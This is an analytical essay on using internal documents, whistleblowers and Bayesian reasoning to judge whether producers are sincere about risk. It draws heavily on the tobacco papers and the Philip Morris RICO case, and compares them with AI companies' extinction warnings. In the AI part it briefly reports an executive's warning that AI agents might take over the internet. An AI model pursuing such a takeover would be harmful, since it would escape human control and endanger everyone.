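# Internal documents and whistleblowers as tests of whether producers mean what they say about risk

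## What the test asks and what counts as insincerity

A company that sells a dangerous product usually knows more about the danger than its customers or regulators do. To judge whether the company means what it says, outsiders can compare its public statements with its internal documents, its conduct, and the accounts of employees who leave or speak out. In the standard example, cigarette makers spent decades publicly denying a danger that their own staff acknowledged in writing.

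Tobacco companies were suspected of believing in more danger than they admitted, whereas artificial intelligence companies warn of danger publicly and are often suspected of believing in less than they announce. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, supported him. President Trump replied that the whole idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Other critics suspect a business motive. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), the technology writer Paris Marx argued that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors.

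Here, the producer is the company that makes and sells the product. Its public risk claim is what it or its leaders tell outsiders about the danger, whether a denial or a warning. Its private belief is what the people inside the company believe about the danger, as far as anyone can infer it. A producer understates the danger when it publicly claims less than it privately believes, and overstates it when it claims more.

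### Sincerity and truth

A public risk claim is sincere when it matches the private belief of whoever makes it. Whether the claim is true depends on the product, not on that belief. A tobacco executive who said cigarettes were harmless and believed it would have been sincere but wrong. An AI executive who warned of extinction to raise money, while privately thinking the idea was nonsense, would be insincere even if the warning turned out to be right.

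Arguments about AI often confuse error with insincerity. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, called Amodei "completely deluded" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. This is a harsh accusation of error, not insincerity, because a deluded man believes what he says. LeCun also described the warnings as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which fits poorly with the theory that they are marketing.

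Critics who call the warnings marketing tend not to call them lies. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, meaning criticism that feeds hype and feeds on it. He discusses, among others, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and who backed Coxon up. Seymour does not doubt that both speak in good faith. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings are part of the sell, "intentional or not". In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) asks whether the executives really think AI will kill everyone,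 then drops the question as a waste of time, since the talk draws attention away from present harms whatever they think.

These claims are about what the warnings do for the companies, and they could all be correct even if every executive were sincere. A motive still matters to the test because it makes it easier to believe that a producer with no real worry would issue the same warnings. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, sorts the alleged motives into three: advertising the product's power, distracting from nearer harms, and persuading governments to shut out smaller competitors. He rejects all three, arguing partly that AI experts with no tie to the big companies worry just as much. That argument mostly addresses whether the worry is reasonable. It supports sincerity only indirectly, because an informed executive is more likely to hold a belief that is common among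 informed people.

### How words and belief can line up

Four combinations of public claim and private belief cover most of what people allege about producers, and each would leave different traces.

| Pattern | Traces in documents | Traces in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Denial with private worry | Internal studies or memos that admit the hazard; advice to keep it out of writing | Quiet precautions; spending to cast doubt on outside research |
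| Warning with private calm | Messages that treat the warning as publicity or lobbying; internal forecasts with no disaster in them | Little safety work beyond what outsiders can see |
| Warning milder than private worry | Private estimates higher than the public ones; edits that tone down a draft | Personal precautions; blunter talk from people once they leave |
| Words that match belief | Private messages with the same degree of worry as the speeches | Sacrifices of money or speed in line with the warning |

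Tobacco belongs in the first row. The sales-pitch theory, taken as a charge of insincerity, puts the AI companies in the second, and Coxon puts them in the third. In posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear. This is one former employee's account of other people's conversations, so it needs support from elsewhere, and Hubinger's reply gives some. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic's staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. But he spelled out only the belief and said nothing specific about executives softening it for the press. By publishing his own number he was, if anything, an example of the fourth row.

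Conduct can be harder to interpret than the table suggests. AI companies keep building despite the warnings, which makes them look unworried. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) summarises Coxon's explanation that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. A worried company that reasons this way and an unworried one that wants the revenue would both train the next model. Internal documents might distinguish the two, if someone recorded the reason at the time.

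A speaker can also be insincere by not caring whether a statement is true, which fits none of the rows. Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call this bullshit, and Jennifer Lackey extends the idea to groups in the talk *Group Belief: Lessons from Lies and Bullshit*. One of her cases is BP's executives vouching for the chemicals used to clean up the Deepwater Horizon oil spill because it suited them to. The files of a company like that would contain a lot about how the public will react to a statement and very little about whether anyone checked it. This is probably the accusation in some versions of the sales-pitch theory. It is weaker than an accusation of lying, and harder to prove, because there is no contrary belief to find.

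### When a company believes something

The phrase "the company believed" needs care because people within a company can disagree. In August 1970 David R. Hardy, a leading defence lawyer for the tobacco industry, wrote a confidential letter warning about indiscreet comments by industry scientists, including references to "biologically active" components of cigarettes, according to Reason's *Actual Knowledge*, a review of books on the industry. The scientists were describing their findings, while Hardy was thinking about trials. The letter shows what Hardy feared and something of what the scientists thought, but it takes a further inference to conclude what the company believed.

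The same problem arises with AI. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, as The Next Web points out, and Anthropic has published no comparable corporate forecast. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that, in general, more senior employees were more concerned. This is one employee's impression. If he is right, how much it matters depends on whose beliefs count as the company's.

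Lackey, who teaches philosophy at Northwestern University, has done the most to connect this question with lying. She uses a fairly ordinary definition, in which A lies to B if A states something to B, believes it to be false, and intends by stating it to deceive B about it. The second condition is difficult to apply to companies, because "Philip Morris International lied about the safety of cigarettes" can be true only if the company had a belief that its statement contradicted. A review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups* describes this as the starting point of her project.

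Lackey argues against Margaret Gilbert's joint acceptance account. On the simple version in *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), a group believes a proposition if and only if its members have each intentionally and openly expressed their willingness to accept it jointly with the others, and this is common knowledge in the group. Accepting is weaker than believing. In *Group belief*, an essay for Oxford University Press, Lackey illustrates the account's appeal with a philosophy department that agrees Jane Smith is the best applicant, though none of its members thinks so. They all think she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. The department defends her to the administrators and works hard to recruit her, and the easiest way to explain that behaviour is to say that the department believes she is the best.

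Lackey then applies the same steps to a tobacco company, in a case she describes as slightly fictionalised. Every member of the Philip Morris board believes the evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is neither addictive nor harmful, and the company advertises accordingly. On the joint acceptance account, the company now believes smoking is safe, so it is not lying when it says so. Lackey considers this a decisive objection to the account.

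A defender of Gilbert might reply that the directors may have jointly accepted only that the company would say smoking is safe, not that it is safe, and a policy about what to say is not a belief about cigarettes. The reply has some force, but to use it an investigator must find out what the directors privately meant by their vote, which brings individual belief back in. The joint acceptance account is also impractical for testing sincerity, because if a company's official position is its belief, the two can hardly ever differ and there is almost nothing to test.

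On Lackey's own account, a group believes something when a significant share of its operative members believe it and their combined reasons do not seriously conflict. Operative members are roughly those with the authority to decide the matter. This gives Marks's remark about seniority some weight, since the decision-makers' worries count for more than those of other staff. It also means a company can believe something its board has declined to adopt. The Philosophers' Magazine's *when do groups know* describes a Philip Morris whose members all see that the dangers of smoking are a reason for warning labels, but none will accept this on the company's behalf because of the legal and financial cost.

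The account is less helpful when a company is split. If the toxicologists are sure of a hazard but the directors never read the toxicology, the operative members may not believe in the hazard, and the company's denial would not be a lie. The company could still be culpable, and Lackey allows for the separate charge that it should have known, which she suggests for BP over the repairs its rig needed. Her condition about conflicting reasons is also open to doubt. If two directors thought a product deadly for incompatible reasons, few people would accept that as an excuse for calling it safe. Some philosophers would stop attributing beliefs to groups altogether. Short of that, the safest course is to say who believed what, and when, and to speak of the company's belief only where the people in charge plainly shared it.

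### Hidden hazards and broken promises

People use "corporate insincerity about risk" for two different things. Hidden hazard knowledge is evidence of danger that a producer has and either denies or does not disclose. Denial involves a false statement of fact, as when Volkswagen lied about its cars' emissions and then, according to the philosopher Marsili, lied again by denying that it had cheated the tests. Keeping quiet is not a lie on Lackey's definition, which requires a statement, but it can deceive people just as well. An unkept safety commitment is a public promise about safety that the producer later breaks, weakens or drops. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules for more capable models. A promise is insincere only if the company did not intend to keep it when it made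 it. Companies also break promises they meant to keep, because a competitor catches up or the people in charge change their minds. So a broken promise by itself shows that the company is unreliable, and showing insincerity requires evidence from the time of the promise. With a hidden hazard, the crucial date is when the company learned of it. A producer can also warn sincerely about extinction in general and keep quiet about a particular failed test.

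### How far a piece of evidence should move anyone

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is true. Bayes' rule then says how to update:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's warnings are sincere, and then reads a private memo in which an executive worries about the same danger. If such a memo has an 80% chance of turning up when the warnings are sincere and a 20% chance when they are not, the likelihood ratio is 4, so the reader's even odds become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A sceptic who started at odds of 1 to 9 would arrive at 4 to 9, or about 31%. Both readers multiply their odds by 4, but they still disagree about how likely the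 warnings are to be sincere.

A public speech is much weaker evidence of sincerity. A sincere chief executive would give it with a probability of, say, 0.95, and an insincere one who found the warning useful would give it with a probability of, say, 0.9. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a reader who began 50% confident that the executive was sincere ends at 51%. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports Coxon's statement that the fears are not a "marketing stunt" alongside the sceptics' view. His words alone are also weak evidence, because someone running a marketing stunt would say the same. The sacrifice he made by leaving is a different kind of evidence, a costly signal, which is an act that would not benefit someone who did not believe the claim.

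Public statements can be better evidence of sincerity when they predate any motive to be insincere. Alexander cites a written record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei talked about the risk of superintelligence, when he had no job in technology and no company to promote. The theory that his 2026 warnings are a sales pitch does not predict that he would have raised the risk then. But the record only shows what he thought in 2013, and people's views can change once they own shares.

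All the probabilities here are invented, and in a real case people would argue mostly about the 0.2, the chance that an insincere executive would write a worried memo. It stays low only while the writer expects the memo to remain private. An executive who foresees discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, might write a worried memo for a future jury to read. If that raises the 0.2 to 0.6, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.33. A second memo repeating the first adds little, so multiplying by 4 again would be a mistake. Finding no memo counts against sincerity, at 0.2 to 0.8, but only if someone has searched the files. If nobody has, the absence reflects which evidence reaches the public more than it reflects what the executives believe.

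The ratio also depends on which two hypotheses are being compared. A worried memo is good evidence that executives are not privately calm, but it barely helps an investigator decide whether they worry as much as they say or much more, because they would write it in either case. To distinguish those two, the investigator needs a measure of private worry that can be compared with public statements, such as a private risk estimate of 40% from someone who says 10% in public.

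## What the tobacco documents showed

The cigarette makers' internal documents became public through theft, leaks and court orders. By 1998 they formed what Multinational Monitor's *Meet the Tobacco Papers* called probably the greatest cache of such documents ever to come out of an industry. Together, they show that the industry understated the danger for decades, though some of the most famous ones prove less than people usually think.

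### How the papers came out

Merrell Williams stole documents while working for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, the American arm of British American Tobacco (BAT). According to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, Dick Scruggs, a trial lawyer, and Mike Moore, Mississippi's attorney general, leaked them to Congress. In May 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, also received a set of the papers, about 4,000 pages, from a source who used the name "Mr. Butts". He and his colleagues added papers from Congress and from a former BAT officer, and the medical journal JAMA published their analysis as a series in July 1995. They concluded in the opening article, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), that Brown & Williamson and BAT had recognised more than 30 years earlier that nicotine was addictive and that smoke was "biologically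 active", a phrase that had worried David Hardy, the industry's defence lawyer, in 1970.

Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company dismissed him in 1993, could report what executives had said aloud. In a deposition for Mississippi's lawsuit in November 1995, and in an interview that CBS broadcast the following February, he said that the company's chief executive knew nicotine was addictive, that the company used ammonia compounds to strengthen its effect, and that a company lawyer had edited the record of a scientific meeting. Brown & Williamson denied his account and sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement. A dismissed employee has a motive to exaggerate, so his word alone would be weak evidence, but the documents support him on ammonia. The World Health Organization's *The Tobacco Industry Documents* (2002) reproduces a 1973 document in which a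 senior scientist at R.J. Reynolds listed ammonia compounds among the ways to increase nicotine "kick".

Most of the documents came from lawsuits by the states. Mississippi sued in 1994 to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and 40 states had filed suits by mid-1997. The industry usually defended itself by blaming smokers for taking a known risk, but a jury could hardly blame the state that paid for their treatment. Minnesota's lawyers pushed discovery furthest. The companies claimed that attorney–client privilege protected millions of pages, but the courts held that they were using the privilege to hide evidence of crime and fraud. Minnesota used only about 2,000 documents at the trial, but when the companies settled in 1998, they agreed to publish everything the state had obtained. The World Health Organization puts the total for that year at six million documents and over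 35 million pages. In April 1998 a committee of the House of Representatives separately released 39,000 documents.

Later in 1998 the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. They promised to pay the states and to keep releasing documents from new American lawsuits until 2010. The library of the University of California, San Francisco, now hosts the main public archive, the Truth Tobacco Industry Documents, and later lawsuits have added to it, as Tobacco in Australia explains.

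### The Frank Statement of 1954

By late 1953 research linking smoking with lung cancer had alarmed the public. The presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response and jointly hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 the industry ran a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which set out the position it would hold for more than forty years. In the federal government's later case, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit appeal judges summarised that position: smoking was not a proven cause of lung cancer, cigarettes did not injure health, and the question needed more research.

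The public relations firm's planning memorandum is the private paper closest in date. It records an agreement that no company would present its brand as safer than the others, or claim that a filter or toasting made it "less likely to cause you-know-what". The euphemism is weak evidence of what anyone believed. Executives who thought the cancer scare was nonsense would also have wanted no brand to mention it, because calling one brand safer implies that the others are dangerous.

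Half a century later the companies argued, in a heading of Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), that the advertisement's pledges "Were Not False When Made". Its claims about disease could be defended in a similar way, because Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who tried the case, found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that scientists had reached no consensus between 1953 and 1964, though the evidence kept growing. But she also found that the companies recognised this evidence internally before 1964, and that their 1950s campaign denied a link that they acknowledged in their own documents.

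The bluntest private statements came years after the Frank Statement advertisement. According to Kluger, Helmut Wakeham, who ran research at Philip Morris, told the company's research committee in November 1961 that his laboratory had confirmed at least traces of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke. A senior Reynolds scientist wrote in 1962 that the evidence against cigarettes was "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". So the charge that the companies lied is weakest for the Frank Statement itself and gets stronger with each later repetition of the same position.

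In the advertisement, the companies also pledged to support research into smoking and health, and they set up a joint body to do it, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. They told Kessler that they had kept the pledge for decades. The evidence at trial showed that the council did fund research, but also that it ran "special projects" to produce favourable results and friendly witnesses for use in lawsuits. The pledge therefore looks like a safety commitment that the companies did not keep. Showing that it was insincere from the start would require evidence of what the presidents intended in the winter of 1953, and the planning memorandum does not provide it.

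### Addison Yeaman's memo of 1963

In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote a confidential internal memo on how to prepare for the Surgeon General's report on smoking, which the government published the following January. BAT had commissioned research on nicotine under the name Hippo, and Yeaman quoted a passage in which the scientists compared nicotine favourably with the new tranquillisers. He then added, "Moreover, nicotine is addictive," and wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

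Documentary evidence of private belief is rarely stronger than this. Yeaman was one of the company's most senior officers, and he stated the point flatly, in passing, as something his colleagues would not dispute. He was a lawyer, not a pharmacologist, but he had the research in front of him. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* places his sentence beside the 1994 congressional testimony in which tobacco executives, including Brown & Williamson's, said they believed nicotine was not addictive.

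The same passage is much weaker evidence about cancer, though people often quote it for that too. Yeaman went on to list lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema as "unattractive side effects" of cigarettes, and the commentary on Frontline's page treats this as an admission. But he was rehearsing an argument between the industry and its critics. He introduced the list with "we will assume the Surgeon General's committee to say" and wrote "We challenge those charges" straight after it.

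Elsewhere in the memo, Yeaman wrote that he hoped research would clear tobacco of causing cancer, but thought "the odds are greatly against success". At best, he wrote, some combination of the constituents of smoke would probably turn out to be conducive to cancer. This private estimate was well short of certainty, but it was gloomier than the public position of Clarence Cook Little, the scientific director of the industry's research committee, who was still saying that the case was "not proven". Yeaman hoped the industry would stop repeating that claim.

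Yeaman also wanted the industry to pay for massive research into lung cancer and to put a warning on the packet voluntarily, and he joked that he did not wish to be "tarred and feathered" for suggesting it. His reasons were largely tactical. He thought a warning would help defeat future lawsuits and a serious research programme would free the industry to attack the Surgeon General's report. According to Frontline, the companies attempted none of this at the time. The memo therefore shows what the general counsel believed, but gives no direct evidence of what the colleagues who chose otherwise believed.

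### "Doubt is our product", 1969

The most quoted sentence in the archive comes from a nine-page Brown & Williamson paper called "Smoking and Health Proposal". Nobody has established for certain who wrote it, but SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* offers "an educated guess" that it was Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor, with help from other marketing staff. John Burgard, the executive vice-president for sales and public relations, had ordered the project. The paper proposed printing arguments in defence of smoking inside cigarette advertisements, and the company later tested such advertisements for its Kool brand on focus groups.

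"Doubt is our product," the paper says, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The surrounding text supports the usual reading, that the company knew the facts and set out to obscure them, less well than this sentence does alone. The writer put "body of fact" in quotation marks and said that, once there was a controversy, the company could "put across the real facts about smoking and health". A neighbouring paper in the same file states that the campaign's first objective is to remove from millions of minds "the false conviction that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer". Its writer goes on to complain of the greatest libel in the history of free enterprise.

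The marketing staff may have believed all this, or they may have been writing what their bosses liked to read. The paper shows that the company planned to create a controversy, whatever the research found, because controversy was good for sales. This is close to the indifference to truth that philosophers call bullshit. The paper does not state that smoking causes cancer, and it cannot show that its writers knew it did.

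The strategy went beyond one firm. In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described its approach as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (quoted in Tobacco Tactics, *Tobacco Institute*). This is more incriminating than the 1969 slogan because people who sincerely thought the charge was false would have had less reason to avoid denying it, although a cautious lawyer might have advised them not to deny it.

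### What Judge Kessler found

The US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade bodies in September 1999 under RICO, the federal racketeering law, alleging a conspiracy to deceive the public. Judge Kessler heard the case without a jury. The trial began in September 2004 and lasted about nine months, with 84 live witnesses, written testimony from 162, and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 she ruled against the companies, writing that they had known many of the facts about smoking "for at least 50 years or more" and had denied them "with enormous skill and sophistication". Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) includes the introduction to her opinion.

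Kessler found that the companies had lied about disease, addiction, their control of nicotine levels, light cigarettes, secondhand smoke and marketing to young people, and that they had suppressed documents and research. But she held that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately avoided making less hazardous cigarettes, which suggests she weighed the allegations one at a time.

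The D.C. Circuit judges picked out many of the comparisons that she relied on.

| Subject | Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | In 1969 Wakeham gave Joseph Cullman, Philip Morris's president, information about the hazard | In 1971 Cullman denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their infants |
| Carcinogens | Reynolds scientists called their presence in cigarettes "now well established" | 28 years later Reynolds called the link between smoking and disease "an open controversy" |
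| Addiction | In 1974 a Philip Morris scientist told the president that habit was "simply not an adequate explanation" for smoking | In 1982 the Tobacco Institute compared the attachment to liking tennis, jogging or hamburgers |
| Light cigarettes | In 1978 BAT staff wrote that most habitual smokers compensate, and so take in more tar to get their usual nicotine | The companies promoted low-tar brands as "health reassurance" |
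| Secondhand smoke | In 1980 a Philip Morris scientist found "little to criticize" in a paper on damage to non-smokers' airways | The Tobacco Institute published a booklet saying that nobody had shown a hazard to non-smokers |

The Cullman case is the clearest, because the same man received the information and then contradicted it two years later. In most of the others, one person wrote the memo and someone else made the public statement, which raises the question of what it means for a company to know something. On appeal, the companies argued that Kessler had constructed a "collective intent" from the knowledge of many employees without showing that any one of them meant to deceive.

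The appeal judges also doubted that such a theory was sound. They looked instead for the state of mind of the officers who made, ordered or approved each statement, a somewhat narrower group than the operative members in Jennifer Lackey's account of group belief. They thought a judge could infer this state of mind if company research had established a point, employees had accepted it in internal memos, and a senior executive then publicly stated the opposite, even if the executive had not received those particular memos. Kessler had called it "absurd" to suppose that people of that rank did not know what their own research departments had found.

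William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he had never talked with a scientist there who denied that smoking caused disease. When he discussed the evidence with executives, they talked about how the company should respond and did not question whether the evidence was valid. The company had hired him in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, which he took as an admission that smoking was harmful. That inference is weaker than the rest of his testimony, since a company might want a safer product simply because its customers were worried.

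A finding of fraud is slightly broader than a finding of lying. The court accepted reckless disregard for the truth as sufficient, so an executive who never cared to find out whether a statement was true could be as liable as one who knew it was false. For many of the individual statements, the record may not show which was the case.

In May 2009 the appeal court upheld most of the ruling. It dismissed the trade bodies from the case and sent back four parts of Kessler's order on remedies. It checked only whether her factual findings were clearly wrong, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a second independent verdict would be. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

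A later appeal ruling left the finding of deception in place. However, the judges ruled that the companies could not be made to announce that they had deliberately deceived the public, because RICO allows only remedies that prevent future violations (Justia, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, 2015). The companies did have to publish corrective statements about the health effects and addictiveness of smoking, which began appearing in shops in 2023, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Timeline*.

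### The companies' defence

Tobacco companies have long complained that their critics take a few damaging sentences out of context from millions of pages. The 1963 and 1969 papers show that the complaint is sometimes fair. It is much weaker against Kessler's findings, which rest on thousands of exhibits. The companies held all the files and had a nine-month trial to produce any context that would help them. On secondhand smoke, the appeal judges noted that the companies never disputed the accuracy of the findings about what they knew. The companies were also to blame for some of the missing context. Eleven Philip Morris executives and officers had broken the court's order to preserve evidence, and in 2004 Kessler barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, according to the Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

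A better defence is that people inside the firms honestly disagreed about the science. This is plausible for the early 1950s, and some later documents also suggest a sincere dispute about what counts as proof. In 1977 a senior Philip Morris scientist reported that representatives of the British companies accepted smoking as a direct cause of several diseases. He explained that, like the British medical establishment, they considered a consistent statistical association enough to assume causation. He probably would not have explained this if everyone at Philip Morris had already held that view. Yeaman, too, privately listed the Surgeon General's "reliance on statistics" as a weakness to attack.

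But disputing the standard of proof is very different from believing that cigarettes are safe, and Farone's recollections cover the same company in the same years. The companies pointed out that scientists reached no consensus on secondhand smoke until 1986. The appeal judges replied that the question was what the companies themselves knew. After a 1981 study linked secondhand smoke with lung cancer, the Tobacco Institute announced that the study contained a statistical error. Honest disagreement cannot explain that announcement, because Kessler found that industry consultants had told the Institute and two of the companies that the study was correct and that the Institute knew there was no such error.

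The JAMA researchers also argued against this defence more generally. Lawyers had steered company scientists away from certain research, and the researchers reasoned that a company that really doubted the dangers would have had nothing to fear from new results. This seems too strong. A company facing lawsuits might avoid research it expected to be inconclusive, because plaintiffs can use ambiguous results too. The lawyers' behaviour is more likely if the company expected bad news, so it is evidence against the defence, but not enough by itself to refute it.

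The companies also argued that everyone already knew smoking was dangerous. The historian Robert Proctor summarised the version he heard in court cases as "everyone knew but no one had proof", according to Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). The argument may matter in a smoker's claim for damages, where a jury has to decide whether the smoker relied on what the company said. But it undermines the claim that the companies were sincere, because if everyone knew, so did the executives who were denying it.

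The argument that the public already knew has some force against the claim that the companies hid the danger of cancer, since anyone could read about it after the 1964 report, even though the companies kept denying it. But the companies knew other things that outsiders did not. For some time they understood better than regulators or public health researchers how smokers of light cigarettes compensate by puffing more often and inhaling more deeply, and Farone testified that his colleagues tried to restrict any public acknowledgement of this. In a 1978 document quoted by the World Health Organization, someone at Brown & Williamson wrote that hardly any smokers knew nicotine was addictive or that it was a poison, so the company could not easily say later that the public had known all along.

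The companies also argued that the word "addiction" had changed its meaning and that they had merely kept to the older, narrower one. The meaning did change, and the Surgeon General's 1964 report itself classed smoking as a habit, not an addiction. But Yeaman had privately used the stronger word six months before that report came out. The industry's representatives also later testified that nicotine did not cause addiction "or dependence", and a change in the definition of addiction cannot justify their denial of dependence.

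### What made the evidence strong

In the tobacco papers, people at different firms and in different decades reached the same view of nicotine, so it can't be dismissed as one employee's pessimism. A senior BAT scientist wrote in 1961 that "smokers are nicotine addicts". A Philip Morris chemist suggested in 1972 that colleagues think of the cigarette as "a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine", and a 1991 Reynolds research report contains the line "we are basically in the nicotine business". The firms coordinated their public denials, so those amount to something close to a single statement. But they ran their own laboratories, which makes the agreement among their private papers stronger evidence. Because the papers span decades, the denials also can't be excused as one generation of managers being slow to accept new findings.

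The companies' sincerity was also easier to test because they were denying specific things. Whether smoking causes lung cancer and whether nicotine is addictive are questions of fact about a product that millions of people were already using, so investigators could check whether the people writing internal memos accepted those facts. One of the companies, Liggett, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and it cooperated with the government, which makes it harder to argue that a cigarette maker could see the matter only one way. Sincerity is much harder to test when a company predicts what a technology may do in ten years, because two people can read the same test results and sincerely expect different outcomes.

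Finally, many of the authors did not expect outsiders to read what they wrote, though this was truer of the earlier papers than of the later ones. In April 1984 a Reynolds newsletter called *Legal Briefs* advised employees on writing memos and warned them that a subpoena could reach papers in their desks or at home. It added that marking a memo "destroy after reading" only told the other side's lawyer that this was the smoking gun. A draft speech to Reynolds staff told them to assume that their words would end up on the front page. Another approach appears in a handwritten note, later an exhibit in the Minnesota case, about shipping documents to Cologne and destroying letters once the writer had acted on them. A cautious memo from the 1980s onwards therefore reveals little about what its writer believed, because the lawyers had told everyone to write that way. A frank one is still good evidence,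 since its writer had been warned.

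## How researchers infer a company's beliefs from its documents

Anyone can find a damning sentence by searching an archive of millions of pages. Since 1995, public health researchers have developed a procedure for searching the tobacco archive and interpreting the results. Others have used it for new subjects. *Use of a Critical Constructivist, Community-Engaged Approach to Understand Commercial Determinants*, for example, applies it to the commercial causes of breast cancer. Researchers studying the oil company ExxonMobil used more formal coding and statistics.

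### Searching the tobacco archive

Researchers start with a question narrow enough to search for. When the US Food and Drug Administration wanted to know what cigarette makers had learned about menthol, a group of researchers went to the archive, which by January 2011 held more than 11 million documents. They suggested that a researcher might first ask how the industry sells menthol cigarettes to young adults, then narrow this to how one company, Lorillard, used focus groups to find messages that would appeal to young women. Questions about belief also need to be narrowed, for example from whether Philip Morris knew that smoking was dangerous to what its scientists told its president before a particular denial.

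The first search terms usually return far too many documents. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris, began with phrases such as "nicotine addiction" and "addiction position", which produced more than 40,000 results. The menthol researchers read the first 50 to 350 results of each search, ranked by roughly how often the search term appeared per page. This ranking favours short documents, so they sometimes sorted by date instead and sampled each decade. They also threw out duplicates, which made up at least 647 of the 2,798 results in one search for an employee's surname and menthol. Some copies have handwritten notes in the margin, which the scanning software often can't read. Missing these notes could weaken a study of belief, because a note in an executive's handwriting is good evidence that he read the report.

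Researchers use the results of their first searches to choose the next ones, a technique they call snowballing. In *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'*, researchers first searched for the phrase "Americans with Disabilities Act", then for the people, organisations and lawsuits mentioned in the documents they found. They also looked at neighbouring documents, which they could find because lawyers stamp sequential "Bates numbers" on every page they hand over in a lawsuit. In all, they retrieved about 5,300 documents. Neighbouring documents often supply missing context, as they do for Brown & Williamson's "Doubt is our product".

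A search for "menthol" will miss documents in which Brown & Williamson staff called it Kintolly, Tolkin or Polar Bear. Cullen, Wayne and colleagues (2005), in *A Guide to Deciphering the Internal Codes Used by the Tobacco Industry*, compiled an initial list of more than 5,000 such codes. They started with glossaries the companies had written for their own staff, including a 1987 Brown & Williamson list with 875 entries. Some codes followed a system. Philip Morris, for example, ran its research on the psychology of smoking as Project 1600 and numbered the offshoots 1610 and 1620. Brown & Williamson named surveys of smokers' attitudes after signs of the zodiac but did not use Cancer. Philip Morris also named projects after rivers, and Cullen and colleagues could not find a reason for those names.

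Code names are weak evidence that a company was hiding a danger. Many of the codes in the guide refer to flavourings or to attempts to copy Marlboro, which any manufacturer would want to hide from competitors. More suspiciously, BAT staff asked in a 1974 memo for menthol to be left out of invoices for toxicity studies, but the menthol researchers could not tell whom the company was hiding it from.

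Patterns in project code names can also mislead. Cullen and colleagues explain that R.J. Reynolds gave its projects against Marlboro two-letter names beginning with M, but one of their examples, Project MO, was an attempt to replace Newport as the leading menthol brand for young smokers. They also list the Hippo research on nicotine under Reynolds. This seems to be a mistake, because the document they cite is from Brown & Williamson and the research was BAT's.

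After collecting relevant documents, researchers put them in date order to see whether the company knew about a risk before denying it. The researchers who studied Philip Morris's views on addiction built a timeline of changes in the company's position. When a document was ambiguous, they searched for its author or project, and they left out content they could not verify. Outside sources help show whether a company acted on a plan described in a memo. The disability researchers used congressional hearings, committee reports and votes, while *Beyond the brotherhood*, a study of the tobacco pouches called Skoal Bandits, drew on annual reports, the trade press and collections of old advertisements.

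Researchers aim to stop at saturation, when new searches keep returning documents they have already seen. They also use rules of thumb. The menthol researchers, for example, usually moved on after scanning 200 results without finding anything relevant. One of them ran 48 searches and read every result for 32. Reaching saturation means that someone has searched an archive thoroughly, but the archive itself may still be incomplete.

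### What authors left out about their methods

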